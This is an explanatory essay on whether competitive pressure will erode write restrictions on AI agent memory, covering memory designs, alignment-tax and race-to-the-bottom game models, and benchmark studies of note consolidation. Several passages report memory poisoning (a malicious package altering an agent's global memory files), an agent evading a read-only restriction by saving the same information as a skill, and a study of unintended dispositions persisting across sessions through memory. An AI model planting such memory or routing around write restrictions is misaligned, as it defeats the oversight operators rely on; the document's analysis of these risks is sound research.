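# Whether competitive pressure will erode write restrictions on AI agent memory

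## What a memory write restriction is and why competition might remove it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as files, search and code. Many agents now have persistent memory, which is stored text they can read in later sessions. A write restriction is a system-enforced rule on who may add, change or delete that text. One common restriction makes the memory read-only for the agent. Another holds each new entry until a person approves it, and a third lets the agent add entries but not edit old ones.

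Write restrictions can cause an agent to repeat mistakes because it cannot update its notes, or require people to spend working hours approving notes. According to two arguments from the AI safety literature, the alignment tax and the race to the bottom, competing companies will stop accepting such drawbacks. But companies also face pressure to keep restrictions. Courts can award damages, privacy law limits what companies may do with personal data, auditors ask for records, and users may distrust a memory they cannot inspect. Whether restrictions on agent memory survive will depend on the balance between these pressures, which may differ between a shopping assistant and a hospital.

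### How persistent memory works

A language model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it, so whatever an agent works out during a session is lost when the session ends unless a program saves it. *Using agent memory*, Anthropic's documentation for developers, describes a typical arrangement. Each session starts with a fresh context. To carry information between sessions, a developer attaches a "memory store", a collection of text documents that the agent sees as a directory of files. The agent reads and edits them with the same tools it uses for other files, and the system adds a short description of the store to the instructions at the start of the session.

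Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, divide the handling of agent memory into three operations. Formation turns some of what a session produced (φ), such as tool outputs, partial plans and feedback, into candidate entries, M′ = F(M, φ), where M is the existing memory. Evolution merges the candidates with older entries, resolves conflicts and discards what looks useless, M″ = E(M′). Retrieval selects text relevant to the current task, m = R(M, o, Q), where o is the agent's current observation and Q is the task. The agent chooses its action based on o, m and Q. In these terms, a write restriction limits F and E but not R. A read-only memory can still influence the agent's actions, but the agent's own sessions cannot change its contents.

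Text can enter an agent's memory by several routes. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) distinguishes explicit instructions to save something from entries the agent makes because it judges them worth keeping. Two other routes need little or no human prompting. The system may save a summary of the history when the context window fills up or a session closes, and an agent may turn a successful piece of work into a reusable procedure. A rule that covers only explicit instructions to save leaves the other three routes unrestricted.

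In consolidation, a model rewrites past sessions or notes into shorter summaries or lessons. This differs from keeping the raw record, which is the unedited transcript of what people and the agent said and did.

### From no memory to self-edited memory

In a hypothetical case, an agent handles purchasing for a small company that fits out offices. In March, a client emails the company to say that supplier X was quick last time and that the company should use them for this order. The agent's candidate note reads "the client prefers supplier X", which goes a little further than the email.

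An agent with no persistent memory loses the note when the session ends. The account manager has to mention supplier X again in April, but any error in the note is lost too. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, lists five agents without persistent memory. Four of them exist mainly to run benchmark tests, where each task is independent of the others. The fifth, OpenHands, is in wide everyday use, though it loads static project instructions that partly make up for the missing memory.

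An agent with read-only memory can read what people have written there but cannot change it. The coding assistant Aider, for example, takes a read-only configuration file from its user. In Anthropic's product, the developer chooses the access mode when attaching a memory store. The default is read and write. If the developer chooses read-only, the file system rejects any write, so the restriction does not depend on the model following instructions. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a company-wide store that agents can only read, alongside per-user stores that they can also change. In the purchasing case, a manager would enter the supplier preference by hand, perhaps with the qualification "for lighting". If the client falls out with supplier X in June and tells only the agent, the agent cannot record it, and wrong orders may continue until a person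 edits the file.

Human-curated memory loosens this restriction by letting the agent draft entries for a person to approve. The account manager sees "the client prefers supplier X" in a queue, remembers the email, and narrows the entry to "asked for supplier X on the March order". The quality of the memory then depends on how carefully the approver reads each entry, and they will probably read less carefully as the queue grows.

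Append-only memory keeps the history without a queue. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), a system in which agents build up their own skills, the agent adds short blocks to the end of a text file and never edits or deletes what is already there. The stated benefit is that several sessions can safely read the file at once. A restriction that engineers adopt for convenience can survive without a safety argument. But Supplier X would appear twice in such a file, as preferred in March and as dropped in June, and the agent would have to work out each time that the later entry overrides the earlier one.

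Some designs restrict writes to only part of an agent's memory. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) presents a system called SOMEM, in which the agent may regroup and rewrite its topic notes while the source records stay immutable. The system stages each edit and installs it only after checking, among other things, that references to sources and links between notes still resolve and that dates are valid. If an edit fails, the previous version stays in place. These structural checks would catch a supplier note that had lost its pointer to the March email, but not one that pointed to the email and misstated its contents.

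Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) go further in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Their design, Anti-Persistence, stores no summaries. It keeps records of past tasks and their outcomes, writes guidance from them when a new task needs it, and discards the guidance afterwards. The agent would never save "The client prefers supplier X" as a standing note. In April it would reread the March record, which still includes the words "for this order".

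The least restricted kind is self-edited memory, which the agent may add to, rewrite and delete without approval. When the client drops supplier X in June, the agent replaces the old note at once, with no queue and no contradictory entries. Many such systems also consolidate memory in the background. Hermes-Agent, a framework for personal agents, by default runs a curator process that rewrites entries in the user's profile and in memory. Anthropic offers a "dreaming" session, which merges fragmented notes into a separate new store so that the original survives until the developer deletes it. A consolidation pass over the March note, a thank-you message and a repeat order could produce the instruction "always order from supplier X", which nobody ever gave.

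An audit log records who changed what and when but forbids nothing, so it can accompany any of the restrictions in this range but isn't one itself. Anthropic's stores create an immutable version at every change and keep each version for 30 days, with the recent versions of a live entry kept for longer. A manager who wondered why the company kept buying from supplier X could trace the wording back through those versions if they were still kept.

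### Why people want restrictions

A developer can check an agent without memory one session at a time. If the prompt is clean and the agent has permission for its tool calls, little from its past can cause problems. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, that this no longer holds when memory persists. A months-old summary can override fresh evidence because it matches the search better, and a cached permission can remain in force after the user no longer intends it. When they coded the literature, they found that research concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing or retracting it.

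Errors are the most ordinary worry. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which an agent's decisions determine what enters memory and memory shapes its later decisions, so a single bad entry can affect many steps. Wang and colleagues add a mechanism they call error reproduction. Suppose an agent follows the rule "always order from supplier X" for nine orders, and then somebody deletes the rule. The nine orders remain in the record, and the next consolidation pass may infer from them that the client prefers supplier X. The researchers found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account, but these do not prove that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

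A write restriction preserves whatever is already in memory, including errors, so its value depends on who filled the memory and how carefully. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested a driving agent, AgentDriver, with a memory that was fixed from the start. The agent did well when the stored examples were correct, but its performance fell rapidly within 500 runs when noise was added to them. The paper also warns that faulty records get into memory in many cases even when people inspect what the agent did.

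Agents' notes also often state users' claims with more authority than the users did. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models in two agent frameworks on 1,600 tasks. In each task, a simulated user pressed a questionable claim during a first chat. The experimenters then wiped the conversation, kept the agent's notes, and asked three neutral questions in a new session. The agent's answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of the runs where it had saved the claim, compared with 35.6% of the runs where it had not. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had, as happened with supplier X.

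The gap between 68.1% and 35.6% probably overstates the effect of saving, since the agents chose what to save and may have saved claims they were inclined to accept anyway. In a further test on one model, MiniMax-M3, a strong instruction against saving brought failures back to the level of runs that had saved nothing, which supports the view that saving itself causes failures. Newer models failed far less often. In the Hermes-Agent framework, the failure rate was about 71% for GPT-5.5 and 15% for GPT-6-Sol. If that trend continues, one reason for restrictions weakens, although Mao and colleagues found that a saved note still more than doubled the failure rate of the later generations.

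Attackers can also plant text in an agent's memory. Text planted in one session can influence sessions long after the attacker has left, and a filter on the current prompt will not find it. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious software package altered the global memory files of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The change persisted across projects, sessions and reboots.

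The most speculative worry is that an agent with a goal its operators did not intend could leave notes that keep later sessions working towards it. In the nearest experiment, reported in *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave a small model a self-description that favoured quick, decisive answers and let it accumulate memories under that description. Tallam then restored the original, more cautious description but kept the memories. The untouched agent scored 2.0 for decisive style, the altered agent 7.0 and the restored agent 5.4, so 68% of the shift (3.4 of 5.0 points) remained. The test used five tasks and another language model as judge, and the experimenter had given the agent its disposition. It shows how an aim could carry over between sessions, but is not evidence that any agent has formed such an aim and preserved it this way.

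Tallam's framework also explains why reviewers lose track of what shapes an agent's behaviour. They can read a stored note without knowing how strongly it will affect future decisions. Tallam scores the difficulty of governing each changeable part of an agent as g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε), where μ is how often the part changes, c is how strongly it affects behaviour, r is how easily people can reverse a change, o is how well they can observe it, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With Tallam's illustrative values, memory scores 0.61 and a written self-description scores 0.02, mainly because people can easily read and revert the self-description. In this formula, a read-only rule lowers μ, while an audit log raises o and r without reducing how often the agent writes.

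### Limits on one file are not enough

A restriction on the memory tool works only if the agent cannot save the same information somewhere else that lasts. *Bad Memory* examines coding agents that load instruction and knowledge files at the start of each session and may update those files. These files act as memory even if they are not called that. Mao and colleagues found user claims in a user profile, a memory file, and skills, which are saved procedures that the agent can reuse. Ding and colleagues extend the list to task ledgers, permissions, credentials and triggers for future action.

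If the purchasing agent's operator makes the client file read-only, the agent can still save a skill called "placing an order for this client", whose second step is to open supplier X's catalogue. The agent has not changed the client file, but supplier X still gets the next order. Buyers therefore learn little from a vendor's statement that memory is read-only unless they also know which other files the agent can change.

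### The alignment tax

The first argument that such restrictions will disappear starts from the alignment tax they impose. LessWrong's *alignment tax*, an entry on a forum for AI safety research, defines the tax as what developers give up to ensure that an AI system is aligned (that it does what people intend), compared with building an unaligned alternative. They may give up time, computing power or performance. The tax could range from zero, which would leave nobody with a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to the loss of all the system's usefulness. Real cases should fall between the two.

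Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. An early version appears in Yudkowsky's essay *aligning adds time*, which proposes that a careful project to build advanced AI would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less, than one that took every shortcut. Yudkowsky argued mostly from examples in other fields, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch. Christiano distinguished two responses to the tax: those in charge can accept it, or researchers can reduce it.

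*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, shows most clearly how making an AI system safer can put its developer at a competitive disadvantage. Leike separates performance taxes (the safer system does worse at something), development taxes (it takes more money and effort to build) and time-to-deployment taxes (it arrives later). Performance taxes matter most in a competitive market, because customers who care about the weakened capability can switch to a rival without that weakness. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive where switching is easy, as it is for businesses that use models through an API. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he notes that the products also differed in other ways.

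Leike also expresses the tax in money by measuring how much extra computing the safer system needs at the time of use to match the other one. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better, the tax is 100%. The method suits append-only memory quite well, since an agent that reads a longer and partly contradictory file uses more computing on each task. It suits human-curated memory badly, because the account manager spends minutes on every note for as long as the agent runs, and the total grows as customers use it more. That time is neither a development cost nor a delay before launch.

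An alignment tax can also be negative, meaning that alignment improves performance. Leike reports that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions over those of an untuned model more than a hundred times its size. Write restrictions on memory may have a similar effect. Anti-Persistence, which forbids lasting summaries, had a higher overall success rate than the designs that kept them. Whether write restrictions reduce performance therefore has to be measured, and the alignment tax argument applies only where they do.

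### The race to the bottom

A tax alone explains why one company might drop a restriction, but not why a whole industry would do so against its own wishes. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains how this can happen in AI development generally, where companies race to be first. When one company shifts money from safety to speed, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places worsen, which gives the rivals a reason to cut safety too. Once all have done so, they stand roughly where they did before relative to one another, but with riskier products, and each would have preferred that everyone hold back.

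Drug companies gain a lot from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues argue that they don't race to the bottom on safety because companies in older industries bear more of the cost of their safety failures. They credit three outside forces for this. Market pressure works through buyers, who pay less for unsafe products. The threat of damages under liability law makes underinvesting in safety less profitable. Regulation either prevents companies from cutting corners or fines them for it. Together, these forces can raise the minimum level of safety to one that regulators and consumers accept.

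The paper argues that the three forces were probably not strong enough for AI in 2019. Buyers could not judge how safe a complex model was, and regulators had much the same difficulty. Many harms fell on third parties who had bought nothing. Companies could move to another country, and damages can never exceed what a company is able to pay. However, the analysis covers pessimistic scenarios in which whoever moves first has at least a moderate advantage, and the paper acknowledges evidence that late entrants often do better.

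That condition has to be adapted for memory, because dropping a write restriction may win customers but does not win a technological race. Customers may choose an unrestricted agent because it needs less supervision, and may then stay because an agent with two years of notes about their business is awkward to replace. The second effect is weaker if customers can export the notes, as Anthropic's stores allow.

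Askell and colleagues also ask what makes restraint possible. They set out a game in which each of two companies either cooperates, by developing responsibly, or defects. Write a for a company's payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone, and d if both defect. Let p be its estimate of the chance that the other will cooperate. It should cooperate when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

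Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other (high p), when they gain a lot from joint restraint (high a), when they lose little by being the only one to hold back (b not too low), when they gain little by exploiting the other's restraint (low c), and when a general collapse of standards would hurt them badly (low d).

### A game with two firms

In an invented example, two firms sell purchasing agents, both require a person to approve each memory entry, and each earns 100. If only one firm drops the requirement, it takes 15 from its rival because customers like the convenience. Dropping it also costs a firm 5 in expected liability and lost trust, whatever the rival does. In each cell below, the first number is Firm 1's payoff.

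| | Firm 2 keeps the restriction | Firm 2 drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 keeps the restriction | 100, 100 | 85, 110 |
| Firm 1 drops it | 110, 85 | 95, 95 |

Firm 1 does better by dropping the restriction whether Firm 2 keeps it (110 against 100) or drops it (95 against 85). Firm 2 faces the same choice, so both drop it and earn 95 each, though they would have earned 100 each if both had kept it. Trusting Firm 2 to keep the restriction doesn't change Firm 1's choice. If p is the probability that Firm 2 keeps it, Firm 1 can expect 85 + 15p from keeping it and 95 + 15p from dropping it, so dropping it is better by 10 at every value of p.

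If the cost of dropping the restriction rises from 5 to 20, perhaps because courts begin to award damages for bad notes, a firm that drops it alone earns 95 instead of 100. If both firms drop it, they earn 80 each, and either could earn 85 by restoring it. Both therefore keep the restriction, even without an agreement or goodwill. In general, a firm drops the restriction when s, the business it can win or lose over the restriction, is greater than k, the cost it bears itself when it drops the restriction. This condition does not include the harm to everyone else.

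Firms compete repeatedly, and Askell and colleagues note that repeated games are generally easier to solve. Suppose each firm keeps the restriction until it sees the other drop it, then drops it for good. Cheating brings 10 extra in the first period and loses 5 in every later one. With k back at 5, each firm will keep the restriction if it values next period's money at two thirds or more of this period's. The threshold rises when cheating is hard to see. If the rival needs four periods to notice, the cheating firm gains the extra 10 four times, and the threshold is about 90%.

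In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) prove a related result for two firms that choose how fast to develop AI when going too fast risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm's progress stays hidden for a time, mutual restraint at intermediate risk lasts only when the hidden period is short enough. At high risk, restraint lasts however long progress stays hidden, because each firm has enough reason of its own to hold back. A bad supplier note threatens no such shared disaster, so only the point about visibility applies to agent memory. A rival can read in public documentation that a store is writable by default, but it cannot easily see how a competitor's background consolidation works or whether the people who approve notes actually read them.

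### What the prediction depends on

Competition removes a restriction only if s exceeds k. For s to be large, the restriction must make the product worse or more expensive, and buyers must notice the difference and care enough to switch. Otherwise, a rival can't win customers by dropping the restriction.

For k to be small, much of the harm must fall on people other than the firm and its paying customers, because customers who suffer from bad notes can leave or sue, and either would cost the firm money. There must also be no binding rule, since a fine would add to k and a ban would remove the choice. The prediction needs all four premises, and each may hold only in some markets. A company that buys agents for its accounts department, for example, may prefer the restricted version, in which case dropping the restriction loses business and s is negative.

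The disappearance of a restriction does not by itself prove a race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues draw a comparison with a price war, in which firms would all rather keep prices high but customers gain when they fail to. The firms in the invented game shared a fixed amount of business. Suppose instead that self-edited memory also brings each firm 10 in new business, from customers who would never have bought an agent that needs constant approval. If dropping the restriction costs each firm 5, each earns 105 when both drop it, up from 100. Both are better off without the restriction, so this is not a race to the bottom.

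Outsiders may still lose in that case, so the change may be a bad one even if the firms are satisfied with it. That depends on who bears the mistakes and whether they accepted the risk. Somebody who lets an assistant rewrite its own notes about their shoe size and favourite restaurants gets both the convenience and the occasional wrong booking. But Supplier Y loses a year of orders because a consolidation pass turned one email into a standing rule, though the supplier never chose the product and cannot see the note.

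## Experiments on what write restrictions cost in performance

Competition removes a write restriction only if the restriction makes an agent worse or more expensive. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that whether it does depends on what it forbids. Agents that aren't allowed to rewrite their notes often do as well as unrestricted agents, or better, while agents that aren't allowed to delete anything tend to do somewhat worse. Requiring human approval has a clearer drawback, because it takes working hours, which benchmarks don't measure.

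### Choosing the baseline

The performance tax of a restriction is S − R, where S is an agent's success rate with self-edited memory and R is the success rate of the best restricted design on the same tasks at a similar cost. Most published results instead give S − N, where N is the success rate with no memory. Suppose an agent solves 50% of its tasks without memory, 60% with self-edited memory, and 62% when it can search past transcripts but not change them. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 10-point gain from self-edited memory, even though the restricted design scores 2 points higher.

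*DAEDALUS* (2026), a typical example, describes an agent that sets itself practice tasks and saves lessons from them. The lessons raised its success scores on three benchmarks by 15.9, 10.0 and 4.3 points, compared with the same agent without memory. These gains show that lessons help, but not that the agent needs lasting permission to edit them.

Buyers also see statements from customers, which usually give less detail than product tests by vendors such as OpenAI and GitHub. In Anthropic's announcement of its built-in memory, the retailer Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower cost and 34% lower latency. The announcement does not describe the tasks, the number of runs or what Rakuten's agents used before. The figures still deserve some weight because they come from commercial work rather than puzzles. But if most of the errors were repeats of known mistakes, a read-only file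 of corrections might have prevented many of them too. Such figures can also influence what buyers choose even when the true tax is zero, since buyers who see only S − N may think a restriction would eliminate the whole gain.

Some measured gains from memory don't require write access at the time of use. In *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, built up notes over 2,000 training questions, each of which required facts from several documents. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the model on 500 new questions. Its accuracy was 52.4%, compared with 37.8% without memory. A company could let an agent take notes during a trial period, review them once and lock them, though the notes would slowly go out of date.

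### What repeated rewriting does to lessons

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) reports the most detailed tests of consolidation. The researchers have since added newer models and repeated runs. Their main test bed, ARC-AGI Stream, uses puzzles made of paired coloured grids. The solver infers the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then applies it to a new grid. The researchers generated puzzles of six known types so that they could trace a bad note back to the puzzles that produced it.

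The agent has one store for raw puzzles with their solutions and another for lessons. At each step it can keep a raw example, delete an entry, or consolidate examples into a lesson. In the "forced" version it has to consolidate every time, and no raw example survives the round. The researchers often supplied correct solutions, so any bad lesson had to come from the consolidation rather than from the agent's mistakes in solving the puzzles.

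In the best-known test, they took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had it consolidate the correct solutions after each puzzle. After ten rounds it solved only 10 of the same 19, or 52.6%. When it consolidated all the solutions in one go, it solved 18. (The abstract states that the model fails on 54% of the puzzles, but the results in the body put its accuracy, not its failure rate, at about that level.)

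The drop is smaller over repeated runs. Over ten runs, the model averaged 55.8% with step-by-step consolidation and 70.0% with one-pass consolidation, so even the better method fell well short of 100%. Luck probably explains part of that shortfall. On a wider set of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least half the time, its average without memory was only 58.5%, so it solved many of the "solved" puzzles on only some attempts. Accuracy on the same 33 puzzles fell from 55.1% after one pass of consolidation to 38.5% after ten. That fall of almost 17 points doesn't depend on how the researchers chose the puzzles, and it is about three times the variation between runs.

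Zhang's web summary, also titled *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, shows how rewriting damaged a note about a puzzle in which the solver had to recolour the largest object. The first version gave size as the property to compare. After 49 rewrites, the note no longer mentioned size and described the target only as the object with the highest value of some numeric attribute. The purchasing agent's note about supplier X could lose the words "for this order" in the same way. Zhang and colleagues also found lessons that mixed steps from unrelated puzzle types, and lessons that fitted the examples so closely that they failed on slight variations.

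A stronger agent with full control of its memory might avoid these mistakes. To test this, the researchers used OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, gave each model its maximum reasoning budget, and let it inspect, revise and delete notes freely. The table shows accuracy on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Highest point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% (step 32) | 68% |
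| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% (step 64) | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% (step 64) | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% (step 128) | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. Some decline is inevitable when the comparison starts from the best of several checkpoints, and GPT-5.5 fell by only six puzzles. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each fell by 11, which is harder to dismiss. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished 8 points above its score without memory, so self-editing did not always end badly. Making its memory read-only at step 64 would have kept 18 points, but a developer would have needed regular testing to know when to do so. The test did not include the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models used in later experiments, and those models may decline less.

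The researchers also ruled out some other explanations. Adding up to about 790,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of extra puzzles to the prompt lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, so long prompts alone cannot account for the damage. An automatic search for better instructions raised accuracy on a spoiled memory from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the instructions it found were to treat the notes as tentative hints.

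### Adding, deleting and rewriting

Another experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, comes closest to directly measuring how much write restrictions reduce performance. They gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and changed only what it could do to its notes. Without memory, it scored 38.6%. The table shows its accuracy after 400 steps in runs where it had to update its notes after every puzzle.

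| What the agent could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes only, with earlier notes visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add notes only, with earlier notes hidden while writing | 70.0% |
| Keep raw examples and write no notes | 76.6% |

On these figures, every restricted design performed better than the one that allowed rewriting, though the size of the benefit varied a lot. According to the paper's discussion, the ban on rewriting alone recovers most of the gap to raw examples, but in the table the ordinary append-only design recovers 6.8 of 33.4 points, about a fifth. That is no more than the standard deviation of the rewriting result over ten runs (also 6.8 points), and the three restricted note-taking designs have no error bars. The ban on rewriting may therefore have had little effect by itself.

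Allowing deletion mattered more. It raised accuracy from 50.0% to 64.0% while editing was still banned. Across four versions of this comparison, including some with larger batches and some with agents that could choose when to consolidate, allowing deletion raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points. This counts against strict append-only memory, in which old and mistaken notes stay visible to the agent permanently.

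Hiding the earlier notes helped because the agent could no longer build new errors on old ones. The design is impractical, though, because an agent that cannot see its notes cannot avoid duplicating them. With batches of eight puzzles, it wrote almost five times as many entries as an agent that could see its notes, and eventually ran out of context. Its 70.0% score nearly equals the 70.4% that GPT-5.4 reached with raw examples in ordinary language. The 76.6% in the table comes from raw examples written as computer code, so part of the remaining gap may reflect the format rather than information lost in note-taking.

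Wu and colleagues found evidence in favour of editing. Their agent normally merges similar notes and deletes redundant ones. When they switched both functions off, leaving an append-only memory, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 49.2%. Because they changed both at once, the result doesn't show which one improved accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest it was deletion. If so, the useful restriction that lowers performance least would let an agent remove notes from its working memory while the system kept the original record out of the agent's reach.

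Larger, less frequent updates also reduced the harm. When GPT-5.4 consolidated 32 puzzles at a time instead of one, its accuracy with rewriting rose from 43.2% to 59.0%. When the researchers let agents keep and delete raw examples but not summarise them into lessons, the agents did at least as well as those allowed to do both.

### When lessons beat the raw record

Puzzles with supplied solutions give raw records an unusual advantage because every stored example is short and correct, so Zhang and colleagues also ran other benchmarks. In ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks in a text-based world, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 51.6% of the time without memory and 91.1% with raw logs of past tasks. With the best of three published methods for writing lessons, it succeeded 75.3% of the time.

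In AppWorld, where agents carry out everyday tasks through simulated apps, agents sometimes scored higher with lessons than with raw logs. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with lessons from a method called ACE, 70% with the best selection of logs, and 68% without memory. These differences are small, and the results have no error bars.

Summaries have a stronger advantage over raw transcripts in software repair, at least in token use. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 99 bugs to fix and a pool of 300 past solutions. The transcript of each past solution was between 55,000 and 170,000 tokens long, and a model condensed it into a document of about 270 tokens that recorded the bug's location, its cause, the fix and how the agent checked the fix. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the full REM system fixed 27.6% of the bugs over three runs, compared with 24.9% without memory,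 and used 17% fewer cost-weighted tokens. When given the raw transcript of a related solution, the agent fixed 24 bugs in a single run, compared with 23 in the matching run without memory, and used about 70% more tokens.

The improvement from 24.9% to 27.6% could be chance (p = 0.22), so the cost saving is better supported. However, REM's results are not evidence for self-edited memory, because the model wrote each document once and neither it nor the agent revised the collection afterwards. A read-only store could hold the same documents and give the same benefit.

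REM also suggests that how much memory helps depends on how strong the model is. The short documents raised the number of fixed bugs from 20 to 24 for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 23 to 27 for Sonnet 4.5 and from 31 to 32 for Opus 4.6. The number fell for the two strongest models, from 47 to 39 for Opus 4.8 and from 52 to 50 for Sonnet 5. Chen and colleagues think that a past solution distracts a model that would have found the bug unaided. Each model had only one run per condition in this comparison, and repeated runs of Sonnet 4.5 without memory differed by up to three bugs. Noise alone could therefore explain the loss for Sonnet 5, but probably not the larger loss for Opus 4.8.

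If strong models gain little from lessons about skills they already have, a rival has less to offer by loosening the rules on writing those lessons to memory. This would not apply to facts that no model could work out, such as which supplier a client asked for in March.

### Notes by people and notes by models

Human-curated memory needs to be tested separately, because a person may add knowledge the agent lacks. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to doing this. It tested agents on 87 tasks in fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science, with and without saved skills curated by human contributors. It also tested three coding agents with skills that each had written for itself.

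| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Human-curated skills raised scores by 18 to 25 points, while self-written ones lowered them by 8 to 12. The self-written skills were at a disadvantage because the agent had to write them before it tried the task, from its general knowledge and a look at the files, so they contained no lessons from experience. Li and colleagues examined a small sample of extreme cases and found that the agent had often not opened its new skills. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini runs, it never mentioned them. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skill used up effort that should have gone into the task. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that expert knowledge helps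 than that self-editing does harm.

*MUSE-Autoskill*, the system with append-only skill notes, reports a milder version of the same ranking. On a benchmark of tasks that need particular skills, an agent did better with skills it had written itself than with none, but worse than with human-written ones.

For instructions about a particular codebase, the difference is much smaller. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 138 programming tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written a guidance file for agents. Each model worked with the developers' file, with a model-generated file, and with no file. Compared with no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points and the generated files lowered it by 2. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds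 of file was (p = 0.038). Both kinds made the agents more expensive to run, the generated files by more than 20% on average.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) likewise reports no gain from such files for two leading coding agents. The agents failed mostly because they could not write the right code, and extra knowledge of the project did not help with that. A company that fills a read-only memory with general advice may thus pay for text its agent doesn't need, whoever wrote it.

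None of these studies directly compares human-curated with self-edited memory. A proper test would run two copies of an agent on the same work for months, with one editing its notes freely and the other needing a person's approval for its edits. It would record both the results and the hours people spent. Until somebody runs one, the case for requiring approval is based on the value of expert knowledge and the faults in unreviewed notes, not on a measured benefit from approval.

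### Recalling facts

Learning a skill means drawing a general lesson from many cases, whereas to recall a fact, such as a delivery address or the words of an email, the agent only has to find it again. Strong models do this very well with an unaltered record.

*MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026) tested seven ways to answer 152 questions about one conversation of 419 turns. Mem0, a memory product, has a model extract facts in advance and retrieves some of them for each question. The "full context" method gives the model the whole conversation for each question. Coding agents such as Pi, Codex and Claude Code receive the conversation as a file and search it with their ordinary tools. The table gives the share of correct answers for each model and the cost of the full run with Claude Opus 5.5.

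| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 | Cost with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 78% | 80% | 95% | about $37 |
| Full context | 74% | 92% | 95% | $17.84 |
| Pi | 63% | 91% | 99% | $6.95 |
| Codex | 28% | 88% | 98% | $25.41 |
| Claude Code | 29% | 91% | 97% | $28.41 |

Extracted facts helped only the weakest model, an old one that was bad at searching. With Opus 5.5, Pi got the best score at less than a fifth of Mem0's cost. Most of the accuracy advantage came from an unequal test, because the agents could read captions of photos shared in the conversation and the other methods could not. On the 88 questions that did not involve photos, Pi scored 100%, while full context and Mem0 both scored 99%. Searching the record therefore matched extracted facts on accuracy and cost much less. Codex and Claude Code cost more than full context, so the saving depends on the agent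 as well as the method.

The study covers one conversation, which fitted into every model's context window, with one run per combination. Peng also found a problem that should persist in larger tests. When GPT-4o-mini built the store for Zep, another memory product, Opus 5.5 could answer only 45% of the questions from it, compared with 87% from a store that Opus 5.5 had built. A better model cannot recover what a weaker one left out of the store, but a company that keeps the raw record can have each new model reread it.

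Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, used a much larger set of 3,075 questions from three benchmarks. A model condensed each history into notes of at most 4,096 bytes, roughly a page and a half of text. That model and a second one then answered the questions using the notes, passages found by keyword search in the original record, both, or the full history. Notes and search together worked better than either alone. On LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of long chat histories, DeepSeek Flash scored 0.388 with notes alone, 0.410 with search alone, 0.598 with both and 0.668 with the full history.

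Most of the authors work at MemTensor, a company that develops memory systems, so they have a commercial interest in finding that notes add value. But their result does not favour self-edited memory, because the model wrote the notes once for each history and did not revise them, and the original record stayed intact beside them.

The record also matters when a note is wrong. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, led models to a wrong answer, such as a total of $55 for a shopping list, and then passed a short note to a new session. The note kept either the total or the items, and both versions were the same length. Kwon then told the model which step had gone wrong. Models could usually work out the correct total from the items. With only the total, they had nothing to recalculate from, and four of the eight confidently repeated the wrong figure.

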